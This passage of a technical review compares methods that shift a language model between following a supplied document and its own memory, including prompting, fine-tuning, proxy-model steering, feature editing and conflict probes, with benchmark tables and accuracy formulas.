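$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims in } C' \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{all claims in } C'}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{claims in } C \text{ that } C' \text{ covers}}{\text{all claims in } C}$$

The full task uses $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. If a reply covers four of five supplied claims and adds one that was not supplied, precision, recall and $F_1$ are all 80 percent. No model tested on the full task, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced a perfect reply more than 30 percent of the time.

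The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on long answers paired with lists of their claims. For the second stage, they removed some claims from each list and had the model write a new answer from what remained. The original answer is better for the full list because the new one leaves things out, but the new answer is better for the shorter list because the original contains claims the shorter list doesn't support. To keep the model from learning to prefer answers too thin to be useful, they used a score based on how well each answer fits the request to choose which of the two pairings to train on. They trained on these pairs with a form of DPO that corrects for length.

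Training raised the model's average $F_1$ on the full task from 69.1 to 91.0 percent and its precision on the partial task from 73.6 to 93.3 percent. The trained model also raised matches with the correct answers from 52.5 to 61.5 percent in a retrieval system for ambiguous questions.

The pairs teach the model to match whatever list it receives rather than to prefer one kind of content. But the score doesn't depend on whether the claims are true. One test asks for a biography of Oscar Wilde as the discoverer of quantum mechanics, and a reply must say he discovered it to get a perfect score. The task also excludes lists with contradictory claims, so it doesn't prepare a model for search results that disagree.

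### What the training costs

Much of the data is synthetic, so it is easy to produce in quantity, but it isn't always reusable. KAFT's targets include each model's own answers, so every new model needs a new dataset. Training the 540-billion-parameter version took 12,190 hours of processing on Google's specialised chips.

Fine-tuning for faithfulness can also reduce a model's general ability. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned the chat model Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a document. The model became more faithful, but its scores for following instructions dropped by 37.9 percent. The drop was still considerable among replies of similar length, so shorter answers don't explain all of it.

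Training on false passages can make a model worse at reading true ones. When Goyal and colleagues added altered passages amounting to 10 percent of the Alpaca dataset, the model followed altered biographies more often but did no better on the proverbs, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76 to 62 percent. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on three kinds of passage. Over 11 test sets, its replies contained on average 59.2 percent of the right answers after training on passages that agreed with its memory, 53.6 percent after passages that contradicted it, and 47.1 percent after passages with information new to it. The score was lowest after new information, so contradiction can't be the only cause of such losses.

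The model's stored facts seem to survive better. After KAFT, the largest PaLM model gave a false answer from its training passages to 0.7 percent of questions asked without a passage, up from 0.6 percent before. Context-DPO changed accuracy on the main multiple-choice measure of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by between −2.0 and +0.6 points. Bi and colleagues conclude that the training does not harm factual ability. But TruthfulQA supplies no document, so it can't show how the model behaves when a document is wrong.

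Fine-tuning carries the largest risk. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Training with more supporting text made the models more accurate when supporting text was available later, but generally less accurate when there was no text or when the text contradicted the correct answer. Context-DPO and CANOE go further and directly reward the model for giving a document's false answer. An operator can delete an instruction or set a steering strength to zero, but a preference for documents learned in fine-tuning affects every prompt.

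### An adjustable degree of reliance

Keeping the fine-tuned preference outside the main model avoids this. In CSKS, the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, the large model's weights never change. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model about a tenth of its size, each on 7,568 examples. One learns to follow documents and the other learns to answer from memory. At every token, all three models read the document, the question and the answer so far, and the program combines their logits:

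$$\tilde p = \mathrm{softmax}\big[z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{doc}} - z_{\text{mem}})\big]$$

Here $z_{\text{doc}}$ comes from the small model that follows documents, $z_{\text{mem}}$ comes from the one that follows memory, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of reliance on the document. Unlike context-aware decoding, CSKS gives the document to both small models.

Suppose the large model's logit for Paris is 2 higher than its logit for Lyon. The first small model favours Lyon by 3 and the second favours Paris by 1, so subtracting the second model's logits from the first's favours Lyon by 4. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the two cities tie, and at $\alpha = 1$ Lyon leads by 2. At $\alpha = -0.5$ Paris leads by 4, so the same pair of small models can also move the answer toward memory.

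Each test question offered two answers, one from the document and one from the model's memory. Questions were worth more points if the false claim was more absurd, the passage was longer, or the subject was better known. The table shows the share of possible points each method earned by choosing the document's answer.

| Model and questions | No method | Prompt | Context-aware decoding | One tuned model | CSKS |
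|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, MuSiQue | 38.1 | 53.1 | 37.0 | 54.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3-70B, PopQA | 34.3 | 57.1 | 32.7 | 54.1 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MuSiQue | 42.6 | 52.3 | 67.7 | 72.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, PopQA | 43.6 | 54.6 | 67.8 | 71.8 | 92.2 |

The "One tuned model" variant, which replaces the small model that follows memory with an untuned one, loses 12 to 20 points, so tuning both small models matters. For Llama on PopQA, a prompt alone achieved about 70 percent of CSKS's gain. On the less absurd claims, Llama gave the document's answer 73.0 percent of the time with the prompt and 69.8 percent with CSKS, although the paper describes CSKS as ahead on every measure. The test also offers only two choices, so it can't detect replies that match neither source.

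CSKS requires access to the large model's logits, and the small models must share the large model's vocabulary. Running two 8-billion-parameter models beside a 70-billion-parameter model adds roughly a quarter to the computation per token. The operator can change $\alpha$ from one question to the next, for instance raising it for a trusted database and lowering it for an open web search. The small models don't measure whether a document is true, so someone still has to choose $\alpha$.

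## How the methods compare in the same experiments

SpARE raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that followed the document by 49 percentage points in one experiment and by 3 points in another, even though both used questions from NQ-Swap. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method. Five experiments each compared methods from several families using the same model, questions and scoring rule, so their rankings are more informative.

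### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning on ConFiQA

Anand and colleagues compared four ways to make a model follow the document: the opinion-and-instruction prompt, COIECD decoding, their steering vector ContextFocus, and Context-DPO fine-tuning. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers that followed the document on each of ConFiQA's three parts, in this order: questions involving one fact, questions involving several facts of which one is false, and questions involving several facts that are all false. Each percentage comes from 1,500 questions, so gaps of two or three points may be due to chance.

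| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 35.3 / 30.2 / 12.5 | 58.9 / 29.3 / 19.7 | 47.3 / 37.1 / 28.8 |
| Opinion-and-instruction prompt | 70.4 / 36.9 / 30.0 | 66.3 / 42.0 / 37.1 | 64.0 / 52.1 / 50.6 |
| COIECD | 35.5 / 34.1 / 14.8 | 62.1 / 32.9 / 25.9 | not tested |
| COIECD and prompt | 69.7 / 41.9 / 36.6 | 71.0 / 45.0 / 42.5 | not tested |
| Steering | 70.9 / 54.5 / 53.3 | 67.8 / 40.5 / 35.1 | 65.9 / 47.3 / 40.9 |
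| Steering and prompt | 77.5 / 48.9 / 48.6 | 75.1 / 51.4 / 50.6 | 74.7 / 54.5 / 53.4 |
| Context-DPO | 58.4 / 57.5 / 46.3 | 72.9 / 42.2 / 32.9 | not tested |
| Context-DPO and prompt | 81.1 / 59.8 / 59.1 | 77.4 / 57.3 / 56.9 | not tested |

On single-fact questions, the prompt alone did about as well as steering alone in all three models. On multi-step questions, steering led by 18 and 23 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but the prompt led slightly in Mistral-7B and by 5 and 10 points in Llama-3.1-70B. An operator of a larger model would therefore have little reason to steer before trying the prompt.

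Combining the prompt with the steering vector helped in most cases, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores on multi-step questions by about 5 points. The model gave about as many answers from memory as before, so most of the lost answers became replies that matched neither source. The combination may steer the model too strongly, since raising the steering strength from 2 to 3 had the same effect and the prompt may push in the same direction as the vector. Testing the combination at a lower steering strength would help settle this.

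Context-DPO with the prompt gave the most document answers in all six cells where the researchers tested it. Steering gave the fewest memory answers in Llama-3.1-8B. On questions with every fact false, for example, steering with the prompt gave the memory answer in 10.3 percent of replies, compared with 17.3 percent for Context-DPO with the prompt. In Mistral-7B, neither method consistently gave fewer memory answers than the other.

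The training data favoured Context-DPO, which was trained on ConFiQA, while the main steering vector came from NQ-Swap. With a weaker vector that was also built from ConFiQA, Llama-3.1-8B gave the document answer to 55.2, 43.5 and 25.6 percent of the questions in the three parts. Context-DPO without the prompt scored higher on every part, and by 21 points on the hardest. It is unclear why the NQ-Swap vector transferred so well to ConFiQA.

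#### Time and data

The same experiment measured decoding time, averaged over the three parts.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.91 s for 31 tokens | 1.16 s for 27 tokens |
| COIECD | 5.00 s for 36 tokens | 4.25 s for 28 tokens |
| Context-DPO | 1.80 s for 28 tokens | 2.07 s for 33 tokens |
| Steering | 1.25 s for 16 tokens | 1.18 s for 25 tokens |

COIECD took two to four times as long as ordinary decoding. Steering took less time overall than ordinary decoding in Llama-3.1-8B, but only because it halved the length of the replies. Per token, it took about 0.080 seconds, compared with 0.061 for the plain prompt. However, differences of this size may not mean much. Context-DPO leaves the size of the model unchanged, so it should take no extra time per token, yet in Mistral-7B it took 0.063 seconds per token, compared with 0.043 for the original model.

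Anand and colleagues emphasise that their vector needs only 1,500 examples, while Context-DPO uses 13,500. They did not test how well Context-DPO works when trained on 1,500 examples, so the experiment does not show that fine-tuning needs the larger set. On equal amounts of data, the difference in computing time is moderate. With 1,500 examples, the vector took 0.22 hours on an A100 graphics card and fine-tuning took 0.53. With 13,500, they took 1.97 and 5.58 hours. Less than six hours on one card is little computing time for a model of this size. The difference would matter more for a 70-billion-parameter model, which they steered but did not fine-tune.

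Among the other methods, demonstrations lengthen every prompt, plain context-aware decoding (CAD) needs a second run, and feature editing needs trained sparse autoencoders.

### Demonstrations, decoding and feature editing

Zhao and colleagues compared SpARE, their feature-editing method, with CAD, several kinds of steering, and demonstrations. For demonstrations, the three solved examples in each prompt paired false passages with answers from the intended source. The other conditions kept the neutral examples with true passages. The table gives the percentage of Llama3-8B's answers that exactly matched the intended answer.

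| Method | NQ-Swap, document | NQ-Swap, memory | Macnoise, document | Macnoise, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 26.6 | 69.4 | 19.0 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 51.9 | 37.9 | 73.0 | 26.2 |
| Replaced hidden state | 41.9 | 24.2 | 88.5 | 21.2 |
| CAD | 65.7 | 33.7 | 78.7 | 28.6 |
| Demonstrations | 73.4 | 43.7 | 51.8 | 29.5 |
| SpARE | 77.7 | 47.5 | 92.2 | 30.7 |

SpARE had the highest score in every column, and it also led in Llama2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On NQ-Swap, however, it beat demonstrations by only 3.6 to 6.0 points, depending on the model, when the aim was to follow the document. Scores with demonstrations had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3.8 points across five sets of examples, so a well-chosen set might close most of the gap.

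On Macnoise, all three models followed the document 12 to 18 points less often with demonstrations that favoured it than with no intervention. Zhao and colleagues do not explain this drop. They drew their three examples at random, whereas Zhou, Zhang and colleagues obtained large gains with up to 16 examples chosen for their similarity to the question. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested a weak form of the method, though one that a developer might well use.

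The crude method in the third row replaces the hidden state at one layer with a stored average from other questions. On Macnoise, it came within 4 points of SpARE in Llama3-8B and within half a point in Llama2-7B when the aim was to follow the document. It did nothing useful on NQ-Swap. A strong result on one of these datasets is therefore little evidence that a method will work on the other.

CAD scored lower than SpARE throughout. To favour memory, the researchers set its contrast to −0.8. In the mixture formula for these decoding methods, this makes the weight $w$ 0.2, so the result depends mostly on the run without the document. Llama3-8B still gave the memory answer to only 33.7 percent of the NQ-Swap questions. This is consistent with the model not knowing some of the answers, which would limit every method in the memory columns.

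The researchers tuned every method on the same development set. They tried 31 contrast values for CAD. For the steering baselines, they describe trying different layers but not different strengths, although steering results depend heavily on strength. They also edited four to six layers at once with SpARE. The weak result for the difference-of-means vector may therefore partly reflect its settings.

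The researchers chose the settings by how often a method changed an answer from one source to the other, which favours strong interventions. An operator who also wants to preserve answers that were already right might choose a smaller contrast for CAD.

### Testing only on ignored documents

Zhang and colleagues used the same two datasets but kept only questions that the model had answered from memory despite being given a false passage, so the scores without steering are close to zero. The next table gives the share of these questions on which the model switched to the document's answer, averaged over Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

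| Method | NQ-Swap | Macnoise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Demonstrations | 17.5% | 10.9% |
| CAD | 11.4% | 16.2% |
| Steering Target Atoms | 38.9% | 33.4% |
| SpARE | 62.4% | 51.0% |
| Key Path Identification | 67.6% | 66.1% |

Demonstrations and CAD look nearly useless here, although both had large effects on NQ-Swap in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The way the questions were selected explains much of the difference. CAD does little when the document barely changed the model's output probabilities, which was probably the case for many of the selected questions.

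Such a test also cannot record damage to questions where the model was already following the document. Let $s$ be the share of all questions that already get the document answer, $k$ the share of those that a method preserves, and $c$ the share of the remaining questions that it converts. The score on the full dataset is

$$S = s\,k + (1-s)\,c$$

The table above reports only $c$, the share of ignored documents that a method gets the model to follow, so it doesn't show which method is better on the full dataset. Suppose method A preserves 80 percent of the answers that already follow the document and converts 60 percent of those that don't, while method B preserves all of the former and converts 20 percent of the latter. If the model already follows the document on 80 percent of questions, A scores 76 percent on the full dataset and B scores 84 percent. B is better whenever $s$, the share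 of questions on which the model already follows the document, is more than two thirds. Recent models are usually above that level when the document is simple.

Zhang and colleagues used unselected questions in their FaithEval test, which covered three models, each with settings from either of two datasets. SpARE scored below no steering in five of the six cases, while Key Path Identification gained between 6 and 13 points in all six. These results are stronger evidence for Key Path Identification than the main table. They also show that a method can make a model follow most of the documents it had ignored and still make it less faithful on another dataset.

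The researchers reported the best of five sets of demonstrations, which favours that baseline. For SpARE on Llama-3.1-8B, they used layers 13 to 16, which had worked in Llama-3-8B. Their own search on Llama-3.1-8B selected features from layers 18 to 23, so the choice of layers may explain part of the gap, as it may for Gemma-2-9B.

### Nine methods in both directions

Lou and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing their single steering vector and eight other methods on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table leaves out one of the nine methods, IRCAN, which reweights neurons. Each figure is the percentage of replies that contain only the intended answer, calculated by averaging the published scores for the four models.

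| Method | NQ-Swap, memory | NQ-Swap, document | Macnoise, memory | Macnoise, document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 46.1 | 48.2 | 24.7 |
| ContextFocus | 46.7 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 28.4 |
| PH3 (removes heads) | 51.8 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 28.9 |
| Learned direction of Minder and colleagues | 53.8 | 53.4 | 56.1 | 29.7 |
| CSKS (two tuned small models) | 56.2 | 56.7 | 57.4 | 31.9 |
| CK-PLUG (decoding) | 59.6 | 57.7 | 59.6 | 32.1 |
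| SpARE | 60.2 | 57.8 | 60.4 | 34.2 |
| JuICE (scales heads in two runs) | 60.6 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 34.3 |
| Vector of Lou and colleagues | 62.8 | 59.3 | 62.6 | 34.9 |

The new vector has the best average in every column, but by no more than 2.2 points. The top four methods come from four different families, and their order changes from model to model. For example, SpARE was best for Llama-3.1-8B when the goal was to answer from memory, but it was near the bottom for Qwen3-8B. A developer could reasonably choose among the four by convenience. The new vector needs no sparse autoencoder and no second run, which is a better reason to use it than its small lead.

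The paper makes the new vector's lead look more consistent than it is. For Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Swap, it bolds the vector's 55.5 percent of document answers as the best result, although CSKS scored 57.2 and ContextFocus 56.8. On LongMemEval, a later test on chat histories, it also bolds the vector's results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, although CK-PLUG was ahead on both. The paper also credits PH3 and JuICE to each other's developers, which is probably a slip in the references but reduces confidence in the details.

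Three of the competing methods were also tested on retrieved text. On RGB, whose 100 items have deliberately false passages, the averages were 71.5 percent without steering, 70.6 with JuICE, 75.0 with ContextFocus, 77.1 with CK-PLUG and 83.8 with the new vector. On CRAG, which uses ordinary web results, the choice of method made much less difference, and all five averages were between 25.0 and 28.0 percent.

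The main table has no prompting baseline. Its prompts contain only the passage and the question, so it doesn't show whether any of the nine methods works better than adding a sentence that tells the model which source to use. The ConFiQA experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, since a prompt there matched or beat ContextFocus in most cells.

### TASK Memory

In *TASK Memory* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the document is a short note that an assistant has stored about one fact. The test measures whether the model uses the note for questions about that fact and disregards it for other questions. If the note says that the capital of France is Lyon, the model should answer Lyon for France but still answer Warsaw for Poland, with the note in the prompt both times.

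A steering vector that always favours the document would be expected to help with the first task and hurt with the second. TASK therefore trains two vectors for each note and chooses between them:

1. The program finds a key for the note's subject. It runs the model on several sentences about France and averages a vector $k$ from inside one feed-forward layer, taken at the last token of the name.
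2. For a new question $x$, it compares the key $k_m$ of note $m$ with the same internal vector $k_t$ at each token $t$.
3. If the match is strong enough, it adds a vector $v^+$ that makes the model use the note. Otherwise it adds a vector $v^-$ that makes the model answer as if the note were absent.

The strength of the match is

$$r_m(x) = \max_t \frac{k_m^{\top} C^{-1} k_t(x)}{k_m^{\top} C^{-1} k_m}$$

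The matrix $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, and dividing by it reduces the influence of patterns that most words share. A token whose vector equals the key scores 1. The threshold is halfway between the lowest score among the note's own sentences and the highest score among similar questions about other subjects.

Training leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adjusts $v^+$ to make the note's answer more probable for questions about the subject, and $v^-$ to reduce the effect of an irrelevant note on the model's predictions. Both vectors act on the last token of the prompt and on every generated token. The full system can also load a small, removable weight edit for each note.

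The researchers score each method by the harmonic mean of three rates: correct answers to the original question, correct answers to paraphrases, and answers about other subjects that stay correct despite the note. A low rate on any one of them lowers the whole score. With the plain note, Qwen3-8B gave the note's answer to 88.2 percent of paraphrased questions, but also to 39.2 percent of questions about other subjects. With TASK's two vectors, these figures were 96.7 and 7.5 percent.

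The table shows the score with the plain note on CounterFact, a set of altered facts, and how many points each method changes it by. The rows for the rival methods are calculated from the published differences.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain note | 51.8 | 75.6 | 81.1 | 84.9 | 92.3 |
| TASK, vectors only | +43.0 | +20.0 | +10.8 | +3.9 | +2.2 |
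| Demonstrations | +3.7 | +14.1 | −23.9 | −22.5 | −0.5 |
| CAD | −12.0 | −1.5 | −12.6 | −9.9 | −5.0 |
| ContextFocus | +1.1 | +0.7 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vector of Lou and colleagues | +1.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.5 |

TASK's gain shrinks steadily as the score with the plain note rises. A developer using a model like Qwen3-14B would gain about 2 points from TASK, which must train vectors for every note. CAD made every model worse, presumably because it also amplifies the effect of irrelevant notes.

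On zsRE, a second set of altered facts, the results were less one-sided. Demonstrations scored above TASK in Qwen3-14B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-27B and almost tied with it in Qwen3-8B. Only the 9.7-point lead in Gemma-3-27B was statistically clear. In that model, TASK scored 4.6 points below the plain note, though this difference could be due to chance.

#### How even the comparison is

TASK's advantage over the other steering methods comes partly from extra information. Its training uses the subject and answer of every test note and includes questions similar to the test questions about other subjects. ContextFocus and the vector of Lou and colleagues each use a single direction for all questions, and their developers didn't design them to detect an irrelevant note.

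Zhao, Pu and colleagues replaced each note's two vectors with the averages over all 300 notes but kept the rule for choosing between them. Qwen3-8B then scored 90.9, close to the full method's 91.9. When they instead added a single vector to every question, without the rule, it scored 78.0, lower than with the plain note. Most of the benefit therefore comes from deciding when to steer. The result with averaged vectors also suggests that future versions may not need to train each note's vectors separately, which takes about 25 seconds per note.

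The same matching step helped even without steering. In a test with 300 stored notes, keyword search often retrieved notes about the wrong subject, and Qwen3-8B scored 78.2. Showing the model only notes that passed the matching step raised the score to 89.8, and adding the steering vectors raised it to 95.0. Steering without filtering the notes reached only 83.7, so filtering helped more than steering in this test.

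#### Where the vectors fail

The two vectors lowered accuracy on multi-step questions from 69.0 to 62.2 percent. Answering such a question may require a note whose subject the question doesn't name, and the program then suppresses that note as irrelevant. Using only $v^+$ removed the loss, and adding the weight edit with the plain note gave 76.8 percent.

Steering can also reduce accuracy when an outdated version of a fact is still stored. When both an old note and its revision were stored, Llama-3.1-8B gave the current answer 70.0 percent of the time with text alone and 41.3 percent with steering, because the vectors of both notes were active. Removing the old note and its vectors raised the steered score to 96.0 percent.

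For questions about long conversations, supplying more text improved accuracy far more than steering did. On LoCoMo, Qwen3-8B answered 30.8 percent of questions correctly with about 300 tokens of retrieved facts and 34.2 percent with TASK at the same length. A rival memory system that supplied 6,845 tokens reached 51.5 percent, and the whole conversation, at 19,488 tokens, reached 60.3 percent. TASK is a reasonable choice only if the longer prompts are too expensive.

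### Why one method scores so differently

The next table shows how the same intervention performed in different experiments, always on NQ-Swap with the document answer as the goal.

| Method and model | Experiment | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpARE, Gemma-2-9B | Its own paper | 46.0 | 73.8 |
| | Ignored documents only | 0.7 | 69.5 |
| | Nine-method comparison | 52.6 | 68.3 |
| ContextFocus, Llama-3.1-8B | Its own paper | 55.5 | 75.4 |
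| | Nine-method comparison | 49.4 | 56.8 |
| Demonstrations, Llama3-8B | SpARE's paper | 42.7 | 73.4 |
| | Ignored documents only | 0.3 | 22.8 |
| CAD, Llama3-8B | SpARE's paper | 42.7 | 65.7 |
| | Ignored documents only | 0.3 | 8.2 |

The choice of questions accounts for the largest differences, but the models sometimes differ too. The nine-method comparison used an instruction-tuned Gemma, while the SpARE paper used the base version.

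The experiments also use different prompts. Anand and colleagues told the model to answer from the context in one sentence, Zhao and colleagues gave it three solved examples, and Lou and colleagues gave it only the passage and the question. These choices change how often the model follows the document before any intervention, and so how much a method can raise that rate. On Macnoise, for instance, Llama3-8B with three examples gave the document's answer to 69.4 percent of questions, while the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did so for only 27.3 percent in the experiment by Lou and colleagues. They had also kept only questions that the model could answer from memory.

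The studies also used different rules for matching answers. Zhao and colleagues required an exact match, Zhang and colleagues used a judge model, and Lou and colleagues searched the first 256 tokens for exactly one of the two answers. Lou and colleagues compared their rule with a judge model on 100 replies from each of four datasets. The totals were similar, but on Macnoise, string matching found both answers in 1 reply, while the judge found both in 8. Under a rule that requires exactly one answer, a method that shortens replies may score higher simply because the model no longer mentions the other answer.

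Tuning explains most of why ContextFocus has so little effect in *TASK Memory*. Zhao, Pu and colleagues tuned the strength of each competing method once, on Qwen3-8B, and used the result for all five models. For ContextFocus on CounterFact, the best value was 0.125, one sixteenth of the strength in the original paper. At that setting the vector does almost nothing, so its scores hardly differ from those of the plain note. The search was fair by its own standard, because a stronger vector would have caused more misuse of irrelevant notes. The result shows that ContextFocus does not suit this test, but it gives little evidence of how well the vector makes a model follow a relevant document.

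On zsRE, tuning on Qwen3-8B gave a strength of 2, the same as in the original paper. At that strength, ContextFocus changed the five models' scores by −7.6 to +3.8 points, so the setting evidently did not suit every model. TASK's settings also came from Qwen3-8B, but TASK trains new vectors for each model, which may make it less sensitive to the choice of tuning model.

### Comparisons that are missing

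None of the five experiments tests good versions of all the main families of methods together. The ConFiQA experiment includes prompting, steering and fine-tuning, but not feature editing or changes to attention heads. The two experiments on feature editing include neither the opinion-and-instruction prompt nor fine-tuning. The nine-method comparison lacks prompts, and its only fine-tuned models are the small ones in CSKS. A useful additional experiment would compare the opinion-and-instruction prompt, Context-DPO, CANOE, Key Path Identification and a plain steering vector on one set of questions, tuning each on the same development data.

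That set should include all the questions, whether or not the model first ignored the document, and mix false passages with true and irrelevant ones. *TASK Memory* comes closest, since its score penalises the misuse of irrelevant notes, but it treats every note as correct. None of these five experiments rewards a method for rejecting a false document while accepting a true one.

The effect of model size is also unclear. The largest model used to compare steering with prompting was Llama-3.1-70B, and prompting did better there on multi-step questions. Lou and colleagues report that their vector also works in models larger than the four in their main table, but they did not test competing methods on those models. If prompting keeps improving with model size and steering does not, the ranking from 8-billion-parameter models would be a poor guide to larger ones. Comparing the two methods across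 several sizes of one model family would show whether this happens.

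## Deciding when the document should be followed

Most of the methods described so far move a model toward one source without checking which source is right. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the document is right when it disagrees with the model's memory.

### The break-even point

Suppose that exactly one source is right in every conflict, and that it is the document in a share $r$ of them. If the model gives the document answer in a share $f$ of conflicts and the memory answer in the rest, its accuracy is $rf + (1-r)(1-f)$. Steering that raises $f$ by $d$, whether or not the document is right, changes accuracy by

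$$rd - (1-r)d = d(2r-1)$$

If steering makes the model follow the document 20 percentage points more often, and the document is right in 90 percent of conflicts ($r = 0.9$), accuracy rises by 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16 points. If the document is right in only 30 percent, accuracy falls by 20 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 8 points. Steering toward the document lowers accuracy whenever $r$ is below one half, and stronger steering then lowers it further. In a test made up only of false passages, such as NQ-Swap, $r$ is 0, so accuracy falls by the full 20 points.

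The share $r$ covers only the conflicts, so it also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose that 95 percent of an operator's documents are right, and that errors in the documents and in the model's memory are independent. Then $r$ is about 0.9 for a model that answers 68 percent of the questions correctly from memory, but about 0.28 for one that answers 98 percent correctly. Switching to a more knowledgeable model could therefore make a useful steering vector harmful, even though the documents are the same.

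The formula also assumes that steering has the same effect on true and false documents, which is unlikely in a model that already tells them apart to some extent. In the ClashEval tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o followed the document about 90 percent of the time when only the document was right, and kept its own answer 32.7 percent of the time when only its memory was right. Making it follow every document would raise its accuracy by about 10 points in the first case and lower it by 32.7 in the second. Overall accuracy would rise only if the documents were right in more than about 77 percent of conflicts.

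Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, generalise this argument. They give a system 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If a method ignores $r$, its average score $S$ is a straight line between its score when every document is wrong and its score when every document is right:

$$S(r) = r\,S(1) + (1-r)\,S(0)$$

The best possible score when $r$ is known is a convex curve that never lies below any of these lines. A method that is best at one value of $r$ can therefore be far from best at another. To test this, Pham and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and changes only the supplied facts, which come from Wikidata. None of the 13 existing methods they tested did well with both right and wrong facts.

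### What a conflict probe detects

A system could avoid a fixed preference by first detecting that the sources disagree. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to find out what information they contain. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama3-8B questions with either a passage that supported its memory or one that contradicted it. They recorded the hidden state $x$ of the last prompt token at every layer, and trained a separate classifier for each:

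$$P(\text{conflict} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x)$$

Here $w$ is a vector of learned weights and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The classifier did no better than chance in the early layers. Its accuracy rose above chance around layer 8 and peaked at about 90 percent at layer 14 of 32. A second classifier predicted which source the model would use, and its accuracy peaked at layer 16. This fits the idea that the model detects a conflict before it selects an answer. In the SpARE paper, Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama2-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

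Probing adds little computing time, because the model produces these hidden states anyway. The signal also seems easy to detect with a simple probe. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) found that, in models that reason about images and text, linear probes detected conflicts about as well as small neural networks.

However, a probe trained on NQ-Swap may partly learn to recognise the dataset's clumsy edits. Even a perfect conflict probe would not show which source is right. It would give the same output for a passage that names Lyon as the capital of France and for an accurate report of a World Cup final played after the model's training data ends.

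By Bayes' rule, the odds that the document is right, given some evidence $E$, are

$$\frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{document right})}{P(E \mid \text{memory right})}$$

Suppose the evidence is three times as likely when memory is right as when the document is right. With $r = 0.9$, the odds in favour of the document fall from 9 to 1 to 9 × 1/3, or 3 to 1. With $r = 0.3$, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of memory. A signal that is equally likely in both cases does not change the odds, however accurately it detects conflicts.

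Pham and Tran tested this on AdaCAD, which sets its contrast weight by how much the document changes the model's predictions. When the supplied facts were wrong, the average weight in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.375 if the model knew the answer and 0.367 if it did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. AdaCAD therefore pushed the model toward the wrong facts just as strongly when it knew the right answer. On 267 questions that the model could answer without the document, supplying wrong facts led to wrong answers 19.9 percent of the time with ordinary decoding and 69.7 percent with AdaCAD. Most of the additional errors were on questions that the model had declined to answer with ordinary decoding.

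### ProbeRAG

ProbeRAG, the method of *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), uses a conflict probe to make models follow documents more closely. It works in three stages:

1. GPT-4o splits the retrieved text into single statements. Software compares each statement's meaning with the question and keeps the closest ones.
2. The model reads each remaining statement, and a probe classifies its hidden state as agreeing or conflicting with memory. Special markers then enclose the conflicting statements in the prompt.
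3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to pay more attention to the marked statements.

The probe learns from MQuAKE, a dataset that pairs facts with altered versions. The training loss in the third stage is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}(1-\alpha_{ij})$$

where $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the right words, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, and $P$ contains every pair in which $j$ belongs to a marked statement and $i$ does not come before it. Results were best with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Higher values increased attention to the marked statements but made the answers worse.

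The table gives the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that exactly matched the document's. CANOE is the reinforcement-learning method described earlier.

| Method | FaithEval | ConFiQA, one fact | ConFiQA, several facts, one false | ConFiQA, several facts, all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 53.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 22.5 |
| CANOE | 56.3 | 77.7 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| ProbeRAG | 64.4 | 91.7 | 87.0 | 87.7 |
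| ProbeRAG without the probe | 47.6 | 86.4 | 79.9 | 79.3 |

Most of the gain on ConFiQA remains without the probe. On questions where every fact is false, the version without it achieved nearly nine tenths of the improvement, probably because the training questions also came from ConFiQA. The probe matters more on FaithEval, where the version without it did worse than the untrained model. The probe was 97 percent accurate on MQuAKE but only 82 to 88 percent accurate on the three question-answering datasets.

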